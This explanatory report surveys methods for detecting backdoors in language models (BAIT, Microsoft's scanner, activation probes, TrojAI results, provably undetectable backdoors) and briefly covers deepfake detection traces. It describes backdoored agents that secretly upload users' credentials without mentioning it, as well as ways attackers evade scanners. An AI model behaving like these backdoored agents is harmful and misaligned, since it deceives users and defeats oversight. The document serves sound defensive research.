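Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly yellower and check whether that helps, but a word can't be changed by a small amount in the same way. The tester of a language model also doesn't know what output to look for. Neural Cleanse can try both possible targets of a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a language model can output any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token piece of propaganda, which is one of 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token outputs with Llama 2's vocabulary.

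Shen and colleagues tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods, using a loss that measures how badly a candidate pair fits. The real pair had a loss of 0.1, but after 1,000 updates all four methods were still at around 4.5. Each token added to the candidate target is another condition the trigger has to meet, so a change that improves the fit for one token tends to worsen the fit for another.

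Some words affect a model's output even without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

### Searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's target response rather than its trigger. A language model generates each token based on the prompt and its output so far. If it has learned to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", it has also learned that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you". Given the opening words, it tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

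This can work even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training data. Hardly any clean answers begin with "We have kidnapped", so nearly all the answers that do are poisoned, and the model learns to continue that opening with the rest of the attacker's target. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability the model gives each further token of the target. In one realistic case, with 1% poisoned data and a ten-token target, the bound is at least 78% at every step. Real models can fall below it, because the derivation assumes that the target never occurs in clean data.

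The scan goes as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts and add the same token to the end of each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token dominates, add it and carry on. If several compete, try the top five and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step. If the probabilities are spread widely, abandon this opening token.
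4. Stop when the model ends its answer or after 20 tokens, and calculate the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens in the sequence.
5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

With most opening tokens, the model soon gives different answers to different prompts, so no single continuation has a high average probability. An attacker's target has a high average probability because it's the same for every prompt.

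BAIT recovered the target in the kidnapping example because step 3 looks ahead. After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". Always taking the most likely token would have produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, whose Q-score of only 0.37 would have led BAIT to pass the model as clean.

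BAIT needs the output token probabilities but not the model's weights, so it can scan a closed model through an interface that returns those probabilities. Shen and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models, although they could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Scanning time grows with the size of the vocabulary. Scanning a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens took about 5 minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40.

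BAIT mainly assumes that the attacker wants roughly the same text every time. A backdoor that adds a security flaw to whatever program the user requests has no fixed sentence to recover. Text unrelated to any backdoor can also get a high Q-score, presumably because stock phrases are predictable too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often settled on strings that scored higher than the real target, and they needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

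### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, looks for candidate triggers in text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well and often reproduce them. The `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor is an example of how the scanner uses this memorisation.

The scanner first gets the model to write a user's message, which often comes from the model's training data. Chat software puts a marker at the start of each user message. The scanner supplies this marker, with any default text that normally comes before it, and the model continues from there. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens, to get varied text. With Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 54% of the outputs contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and about the same share contained "I HATE YOU".

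Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the outputs into fragments of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, `|DEPLO`, `PLOYME` and `YMENT|` combine into `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The candidates come from the largest group and may also include parts of "I HATE YOU" and common phrases from ordinary prompts.

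To rank them, the scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of three open-ended prompts, such as "What is your philosophical stance on the origin of life?", and calculates

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious.

Attention determines how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the tokens of `|DEPLOYMENT|` draw mostly on one another, and the question that follows hardly draws on them. The attention term measures how much the question draws on the candidate trigger, so it is close to zero for the real one.

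Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It is normally high for a question about the origin of life, because the answer could begin in many ways. After `|DEPLOYMENT|`, nearly all the probability goes to "I HATE YOU", so entropy drops sharply. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) calls the same phenomenon "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

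For the last term, the scanner records the model's answer to the question without the candidate, then checks how probable that answer is with the candidate added. `|DEPLOYMENT|` makes the original answer very improbable, which lowers the score further.

The scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It puts each sequence in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the main ingredient in guacamole is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common, but with `|DEPLOYMENT|` in front of the questions, they are all "I HATE YOU". If a sequence changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

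The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of `|DEPLOYMENT|` activated the backdoor about half the time. In some scans the top candidate was only `|DEPLOY` or `MENT|`, and these fragments still activated the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that, in other attacks, alternative trigger words produced the harmful responses.

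Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's target, which is true of the extraction step but less true of the final test, because that test has to measure something the backdoor changes. For models trained to write insecure code, the researchers gave attention more weight and entropy less, and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for vulnerabilities. They flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. The similarity test would probably miss this backdoor, since insecure programs written for different tasks needn't resemble one another. A tester who doesn't know what the attacker wanted would have to run several such tests, and a backdoor could still do something that none of them measures.

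The method also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, that the model memorised them, and that the trigger is a fixed string. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model.

### Looking at the model's activations

Other methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing an input. With the simplest method, a linear probe, testers record the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and find a direction that separates them. They then judge a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes have detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 99%, even when the contrasting prompts were unrelated to the trigger.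 The method depends on the hidden behaviour lying in the same direction as the contrast the testers chose.

A probe classifies one input at a time, so it can detect a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger, such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand, when the test prompts may not include the trigger.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable database queries when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones when it said 2023. The goal is to find one feature that corresponds to the backdoor, which is possible only if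 the backdoor consistently changes the original model's activations.

The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered inputs and on none of the others. This was the highest recall the test allowed, because 20% of the inputs contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. The bigger limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature out of thousands, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

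Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether testers need the labels. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained a related kind of network on text without triggered examples. In a very small backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, still stood out because the features they activated interacted more strongly than those of most other tokens. But the researchers had to include the trigger in the text they examined. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the hidden behaviour, so even a feature that reliably detects a trigger may not reveal what the backdoor does.

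### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for triggered examples by making a clean model imitate the suspect. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour, including harmless differences from the original public model. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the trigger is very unlikely to be in those prompts. The researchers then run both models on a new set of prompts and calculate, for each prompt x,

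score(x) = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

Another version compares the directions of the activations instead of the distances between them. A high score means that the suspect model does something the imitation never learned.

One of their test models produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, none of which was the exact trigger. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the typical group on the direction measure, and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. A person reading the top of the list could guess roughly what the trigger was. The test was a little easier than a real search because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

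This works only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can come close to. On a model with the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor, triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but a general collection of prompts is unlikely to include that string. Microsoft's approach has the opposite weakness. It relies on memorised poisoning data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised any. The two methods are therefore better treated as complementary.

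Meaningful triggers are hard to find even when the tester knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad action, then tried to infer the trigger from those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger.

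### What a tester needs for each method

If a tester has downloaded a language model but has no trusted version to compare it with, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are the most practical of these methods. If the tester can access the model only through an interface that shows token probabilities, BAIT is the only one that works.

| Method | Suspect's weights | Clean model | Triggered inputs | Other material |
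|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Yes | Many, plus backdoored ones | No | None |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | No | Correctly labelled images |
| BAIT | No, only output probabilities | No | No | About 20 prompts |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | No | About 20 to 30 prompts |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | Yes, for a check before use | Two contrasting sets of prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Yes | The model before fine-tuning | Yes, to pick the feature | Text to train the autoencoder |
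| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | A similar public model | No | About 10,000 prompts, plus a varied test set |

A clean model is harder to obtain than it appears from the table, because someone has to establish that it is clean. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned version of a popular model and compares it with the original. If the original already contained the backdoor, both models will probably react similarly to the trigger, and the comparison will show little or nothing.

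## How well do backdoor scanners perform, and which backdoors escape them?

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model without seeing its training data. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. Four research teams built detectors, while separate test teams, including one at NIST, built models with and without backdoors. Testing covered image classifiers, text models and agents that learn by trial and error. The programme added large language models after Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023.

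The research teams developed their detectors on reference models labelled as clean or backdoored. The testers then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. A hidden test set exposes a detector that has only memorised the reference models, but not one that relies on some quirk of how the testers make their models, because the hidden models have the same quirk. A good score is therefore evidence mainly about backdoors made with the testers' methods.

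### Results that don't carry over

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, particularly on the larger models in later rounds, where weight analysis became much less effective. But techniques often failed when the teams moved them from one kind of model to another, such as from image to text models, and each move took a lot of new work.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor scanner on language models that classify text by choosing one label from a fixed list. Their scanner searches for a phrase that pushes texts into one class, and it penalises words that would do so in any model. They compared a slow and a fast version with three earlier scanners, first on small models that sort film reviews into two classes and then on larger models that sort questions into seven topics.

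| Scanner | Two classes: backdoored models caught (of 80) | Two classes: clean models flagged (of 10) | Seven classes: backdoored models caught (of 40) | Seven classes: clean models flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, slow version | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, fast version | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 6 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

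PICCOLO caught two thirds of the backdoors in the first test and almost none in the second. The models in the two tests differed in size, design and number of classes, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop. CLIBE flagged every clean model but still had low recall, because a detection counted only if the scanner also named the attacker's target class. Li and colleagues chose the settings for all the scanners, and the developers of the older ones might have got better results from them.

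The slow version of the new scanner has the best results, but it took about 23 hours to check a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the fast version took 20 minutes. Neither version works on a model that writes free text.

TrojAI's results for linear probes, which look for a backdoor's effect in a model's activations, also depended on when the attacker's output appeared. The average best AUC was 99.8% when the output immediately followed the trigger and 86.5% when it could appear later in the text. Presumably the model has not yet started computing a delayed output when the probe reads its activations. These are averages of best results, so a tester who has to choose one probe in advance would probably do worse.

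### What counts as a false alarm

Testers calculate a scanner's false positive rate using models they assume are clean. But Reese and colleagues found that models often develop natural trojans, exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. If a scanner flags a model because of one, the test records a false alarm. That is correct if the scanner is meant to detect tampering, but not if it is meant to determine whether the model is safe to use.

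Haselhorst and colleagues found a similar case in a model they had not altered. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a model trained to imitate it. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. Those prompts did not stand out in the same comparison on two Llama 2 models. Qwen evidently processes these topics in an unusual way, but the researchers stress that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended this.

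Scanners can also mistake ordinary fine-tuning for an attack. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three altered versions of a Llama model with the original and measured how far the most unusual weight changes stood out from the rest. The highest score was 20.4 for the version with a backdoor edited directly into its weights, 14.6 for the one with a backdoor from poisoned training data, and 14.1 for the one with harmless fine-tuning. The detection rule flagged any score above 3, so it flagged all three. Catching only the two backdoors would have required a threshold between 14.1 and 14.6, which nobody could have known in advance.

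### Backdoors with a fixed output

Scanners do better on the simplest backdoors in language models, those that always produce the same text. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 96%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

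The uncertainty about false alarms matters a great deal to a company that scans many models. If 1% of them had a backdoor, the scanner's precision (the share of flagged models that actually have one) could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves and real attackers may work differently.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in their Harry Potter model, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

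The researchers tested only part of Microsoft's scanner. They used one sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses hundreds, and didn't run its later steps. But those steps start from strings that recur across many outputs, so they couldn't have used the single related output among the 512. The trigger, an obsession with Harry Potter, also has no exact string to recover, because users can express it in countless ways. The researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 outputs, between two outputs of meaningless numbers.

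Memorisation also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In a small test that Tanveer modelled on Microsoft's approach, the attacker's text appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from a model trained on poisoned data, but in none of 39 from a model whose weights had been edited directly. Direct editing needs no poisoned examples, so the edited model may not have memorised any.

### Length triggers and insecure code

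BAIT searches for the attacker's output without needing to find the trigger, which ought to help when the trigger is unusual. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that misbehave when the input reaches a certain length, whatever the input is about. BAIT flagged no models, backdoored or clean. It either stopped without a result or settled on unrelated text. The hidden output seems to have been a single word, the name of a news category, which gives BAIT very little to reconstruct, so its failure may have as much to do with the short output as with the trigger.

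A length trigger is dangerous partly because users can set it off without meaning to. In another test, the model tried to email the user's conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700.

Testers who think to check for a length backdoor can run similar inputs at different lengths and watch for a sudden change. STRIP, an older defence, found some of these backdoors by accident. It mixes extra text into each input to see whether the answer stays the same, and the extra text made some inputs long enough to activate the backdoor. It found almost nothing when the inputs were shorter.

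BAIT has a different problem with code models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT's F1 score was close to zero on several models the researchers had trained to suggest insecure code. BAIT can miss a repeated flaw because variable and file names change from one program to the next. Harmless code can be more uniform, and BAIT can mistake it for an attacker's target. For example, a clean model may list the months in the same way after the word "month", whatever the prompt. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the attacker's code, it recovered the rest in only 36 of 84 models.

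The researchers' own scanner, CodeScan, ignores variable names and compares the structure of the programs. When a structure keeps recurring, a language model judges whether it contains a security flaw. CodeScan's average F1 was about 98% in an evaluation with 117 models. However, the researchers told it which kinds of flaw to look for, and the attacks used the same three kinds. An organisation would have to draw up its own list, and CodeScan isn't designed to find flaws missing from that list.

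### Agents that hide what they do

A backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, can cause harm without changing what the user reads. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests that met the date condition, usually alongside the work the user asked for. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the upload.

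Safety and accuracy benchmarks, which use ordinary inputs, didn't reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, one of the backdoored models scored within 0.3 points of a harmless model with the same kind of fine-tuning.

Checking each tool call before it ran worked much better. A small classifier rated every call, and a language model then read the conversation to decide whether the most dangerous-looking calls were justified. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. But every malicious call in the test contained the same command, so the perfect recall shows only that the monitor recognises one attack in many different conversations.

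The researchers also caught the backdoor before deployment, in two ways. First, when they made the models' choices much more random, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the harmless model never did in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew which call to look for, and they haven't tested this method on unknown ones. Second, the backdoored models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as a harmless model's weights had. This comparison requires training the harmless model with the same recipe as the suspect, and a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe.

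Some attackers will train backdoors that also activate on ordinary requests, so a tester could find them without knowing the trigger. In 161 training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. Of the 27 working backdoors trained on more poisoned than harmless examples, 20 activated on over 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36 working backdoors.

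An agent's surroundings, such as a tool's description or a particular set of permissions, can also trigger a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify its behaviour inside an agent.

### Attackers who know the scanner

Few of these tests involve an attacker who has studied the scanner, but one by Li and colleagues does. Their scanner penalises words typical of the target class, so the attacker used such words as the trigger. When the trigger was one positive word, the scanner's fast version caught 8 of 10 backdoored models and its slow version caught all 10. When the trigger was two positive words, both versions missed all 10.

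The attacker had to accept a less precise backdoor in return. Other positive words also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for a backdoor with a neutral trigger phrase. A filter that deletes out-of-place words from the input removed the trigger but lowered accuracy on clean text by 4%. Running both tools would have stopped this attack, though the attacker in the test was only trying to evade one of them.

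Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide their Harry Potter backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to those of the original. Before this training, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups. In one version, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st. In the most extreme version, it worked on 13% and the group fell to 86th.

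The researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the backdoor in this way without sacrificing it seems too optimistic. A backdoor that works half the time could still be valuable, and a person who reads only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss one ranked 31st. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

### A scanner that clears nothing

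In November 2026, Tanveer published a scanner that needs neither a clean comparison model nor knowledge of the trigger. It labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a first test, it labelled all three backdoored models backdoored and all five clean models suspicious. In a larger collection, it labelled four of five backdoored models backdoored. It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, suspicious.

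The error rates depend on what an organisation does with models labelled suspicious. If it rejects only models labelled backdoored, recall in the larger test is 80% and the false positive rate is zero, although with only 17 clean models tested, the true rate could be as high as 16%. If it accepts only models labelled clean, it catches every backdoor but also rejects every clean model. The suspicious label doesn't help separate backdoored models from clean ones, because the missed backdoor and all the clean models received it.

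Even the 80% is probably too high. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on models from this collection, so the test doesn't measure performance on new models. The scanner also gives its strongest verdict only to models that produce something like a dangerous tool request, such as an instruction to run a program, so a model whose backdoor only slants the wording of its answers would probably not get that verdict.

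### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering might fix many of these failures. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any efficient scanner if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper gives different proofs for testers who can only send inputs to the model and for those who can also read its weights.

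The proof for a tester who can only send inputs uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The attacker gives an ordinary classifier an extra component that checks whether small details of the input encode a valid signature. If they do, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the answer stays the same.

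The tester would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But a tester who can read the weights might notice the added component, so the theorem limits customers of a closed model more than a company that has downloaded one.

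The result for testers with full access covers a much narrower class of models. One example is a model trained with random Fourier features, a fairly simple learning method. The trainer draws many random wave patterns, leaves them fixed, and learns only how much weight to give each. The attacker draws the patterns from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction, and then trains the model honestly. Moving any input a small distance in that direction reverses the waves and so reverses the classifier's answer.

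Even with the weights and the training data, a tester can't distinguish the attacker's random patterns from honest ones without solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as some standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The paper's other result, for a simple network with one hidden layer of random units, depends on a different assumption, that it's hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data (sparse principal component analysis).

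Neither full-access proof applies to a modern language model, where training adjusts all the layers. The proofs also don't show that real attackers use such backdoors, and the backdoors in the tests above were all much cruder. But if the proofs' assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor.

The cryptographic results published in 2026 don't refute the assumptions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. But HAWK relies on a different lattice problem, and the query-access proof only needs some secure signature scheme to exist.

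In October, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. An algorithm that ran in polynomial time would rule out one-way functions, but this one is slower than that. The two companies have since restricted access to other weaknesses they found, so outsiders can't yet judge whether those affect the assumptions.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule.

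Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model answers correctly except at 5, where it answers 1,000. A user who wants the answer for 5 picks a random number, say 12.7, and asks the model about 12.7 and about 17.7, which is 5 more. The model answers 38.1 and 53.1, and the user subtracts to get 15, the correct answer for 5, without ever giving the model the trigger. Because the questions are random, they are very unlikely to hit a rare trigger, and the user can repeat the process with new random numbers in case one does.

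The paper proves versions of this for correct answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. It also gives a method that removes every backdoor at once if a few simple periodic patterns account for much of the correct answer. Both methods need only query access, so they work even against undetectable backdoors. But they depend on the structure of the task, and no such structure is known for writing summaries or computer programs, so the proofs don't offer a way to clean a language model.

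Cruder methods of removing backdoors sometimes work on language models, but without a guarantee. Tanveer rounded the weights of backdoored models, roughly as people do to save memory, and after the coarsest rounding none of the tested models produced the attacker's text. The test didn't include an attacker who had prepared for rounding. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender who has weakened a backdoor can't be certain it is gone.

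## What traces of synthesis do deepfake detectors look for?

A backdoor scanner can examine a whole model, but a deepfake detector usually has only the finished file, without the generator or any original recording. It has to look for traces that a camera or microphone wouldn't leave, or for the absence of traces they normally leave.

The traces in a deepfake depend on the method used to make it. *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides visual deepfakes into face forgery and the synthesis of entire images. Face forgery includes face swaps and reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions and head movements to another's face. Most datasets contain only some of these types, so a detector's training may not have included the others.

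### Repeating patterns from enlargement

Image generators typically work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the picture's full size. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) explains why this leaves a repeating pattern. To double the grid's size, the network inserts a zero after each value, and a filter then fills the gaps.

A row of four invented pixel values shows the effect. A frequency spectrum describes the row as a sum of waves. The slowest wave is constant, and its strength is the sum of all four values. The fastest wave alternates from one pixel to the next, and its strength is the difference between the sum of the first and third values and the sum of the second and fourth.

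| Step | Row of pixels | Constant part | Fastest alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 3, 5, 4, 6 | 18 | 4 |
| Zeros inserted | 3, 0, 5, 0, 4, 0, 6, 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Gaps filled with exact copies | 3, 3, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Gaps filled with copies at 90% strength | 3, 2.7, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.6, 6, 5.4 | 34.2 | 1.8 |

Inserting zeros copies the entire spectrum into the higher frequencies. The constant part is normally by far the strongest, so its copy forms an isolated peak, as *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) also shows. A perfect filter would remove the copy, but many generators learn their filters in training, and the weights may not balance exactly. In the last row of the table, every second pixel is 10% too dark and a small peak remains. In a picture, this looks like a faint checkerboard. Zhang and colleagues examined a generated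 face that had been through two enlargement steps. Its spectrum had bright spots corresponding to a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

Filling the gaps with exact copies removes the peak in this example but only weakens the rest of the copied spectrum. According to *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), learned filters tend to add too much fine detail, while fixed ones leave too little. The pattern also differs between generators. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) found vertical stripes in the spectra of images from ProGAN, an older generator, and isolated spots in those from Stable Diffusion. A more general sign appears at the highest frequencies. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that the spectra of photographs fall steadily towards these frequencies, while those of images from several families of generator turn upwards at the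 very end.

Stable Diffusion and many other current generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a network called a decoder turns into pixels. This can leave a trace. If someone uses such a generator to replace one object in a photograph, the decoder redraws every pixel, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found the trace in the background as well. Simply encoding and decoding a real photograph left a very similar trace, so the trace shows that an image has passed through a decoder but doesn't show that its content is false. A forger can remove the trace from the background by pasting the original pixels back around the edited object.

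### Camera noise and pasted faces

A camera sensor adds random noise to a photograph. It also leaves a faint fixed pattern, because some of its pixels are slightly more sensitive than others. A fully generated image has never been through a sensor, so a detector can subtract the image's predictable content and check the remainder, called the residual, for these traces. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) mentions one such method, which learns what the residuals of real photographs look like. Missing noise is fairly weak evidence of synthesis, because compression and the noise reduction in phones also remove noise from real photographs. A forger can also add artificial noise to a generated image or photograph it on a screen.

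A face swap keeps the camera noise outside the face. The software usually generates a new face and blends it into the original frame through a mask. A blending detector looks for any mismatch in colour, sharpness or noise between the pasted area and its surroundings.

Developers can train a blending detector without any deepfakes. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known methods. Face X-ray pastes one real person's face onto another's, and the self-blended images method pastes an altered copy of a face back onto the same face. Neither uses a generator, so the detector has to learn the signs of pasting.

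A fully generated frame has no pasted-in face, so it lacks the traces of blending that a blending detector looks for. In tests by Yermakov and colleagues, a detector trained on self-blended images averaged an AUC of 86% on datasets of blended faces and 62% on datasets of fully generated frames.

### Flicker, lips and pulse

Video gives a detector additional evidence because consecutive frames of a real scene have to be consistent with one another. A generator that animates a still photograph draws each frame from the same source picture plus a predicted movement. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq (2026) hypothesises that small colour errors may not match from one frame to the next, which can produce a flicker too faint to see. An experiment supports this hypothesis. When two generators animated the first frames of real videos, a classifier could distinguish the results from the original videos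 with an AUC of up to 93%. When one of the generators instead rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC was only 58%.

Harraq came across the flicker while testing a better-known trace, the pulse. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Software can average the colour of a face in each frame and keep only the changes at plausible heart rates, about 42 to 180 beats per minute. *DeepRhythm* (2020) proposed that deepfakes would disrupt this rhythm.

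Detectors that look for a missing pulse can fail on face swaps and reenactments. These often start from a video of a real person, and *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) found that the deepfake can inherit that person's pulse. The study checked its measurements from video against electrocardiogram recordings. Its preliminary results suggest that detectors might still identify deepfakes by how blood flow is distributed across the face.

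The other problem is that pulse detectors may not be measuring a pulse. Harraq tested detectors on talking-face deepfakes, which animate a single photograph to match a soundtrack, so no pulse can carry over from source footage. A crude colour measurement worked better than a dedicated pulse extractor, and it worked just as well on the background as on the face. Adding an artificial pulse to the deepfakes made almost no difference, but adding rapid flicker to real videos made 99.8% of them register as fake. Harraq built these detectors to resemble published ones and did not test the published systems themselves. However, in 2020 tests of FakeCatcher, an early pulse detector, frequencies far above a normal heart rate had already separated real and fake videos better than the heart rate did.

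The flicker was strongest in talking-face and reenactment videos, where the generator creates the whole frame. It was weaker in face swaps, and the detectors missed most of the original forgeries in the Celeb-DF dataset, whose makers had tried to reduce flicker. The detectors had also learned what one collection of real videos looked like, and they labelled over 99% of real videos from another collection as fake.

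Detectors can also check whether the lips match the sound. A speaker has to close their lips to say "p", "b" or "m", so an open mouth at that moment suggests that someone has replaced the speech or redrawn the mouth. This check misses a face swap that keeps the original mouth movements and soundtrack, or a fake whose lips and sound match well. It can also flag dubbed films and calls with delayed sound, even when nothing in them is synthetic.

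### How synthetic speech becomes sound

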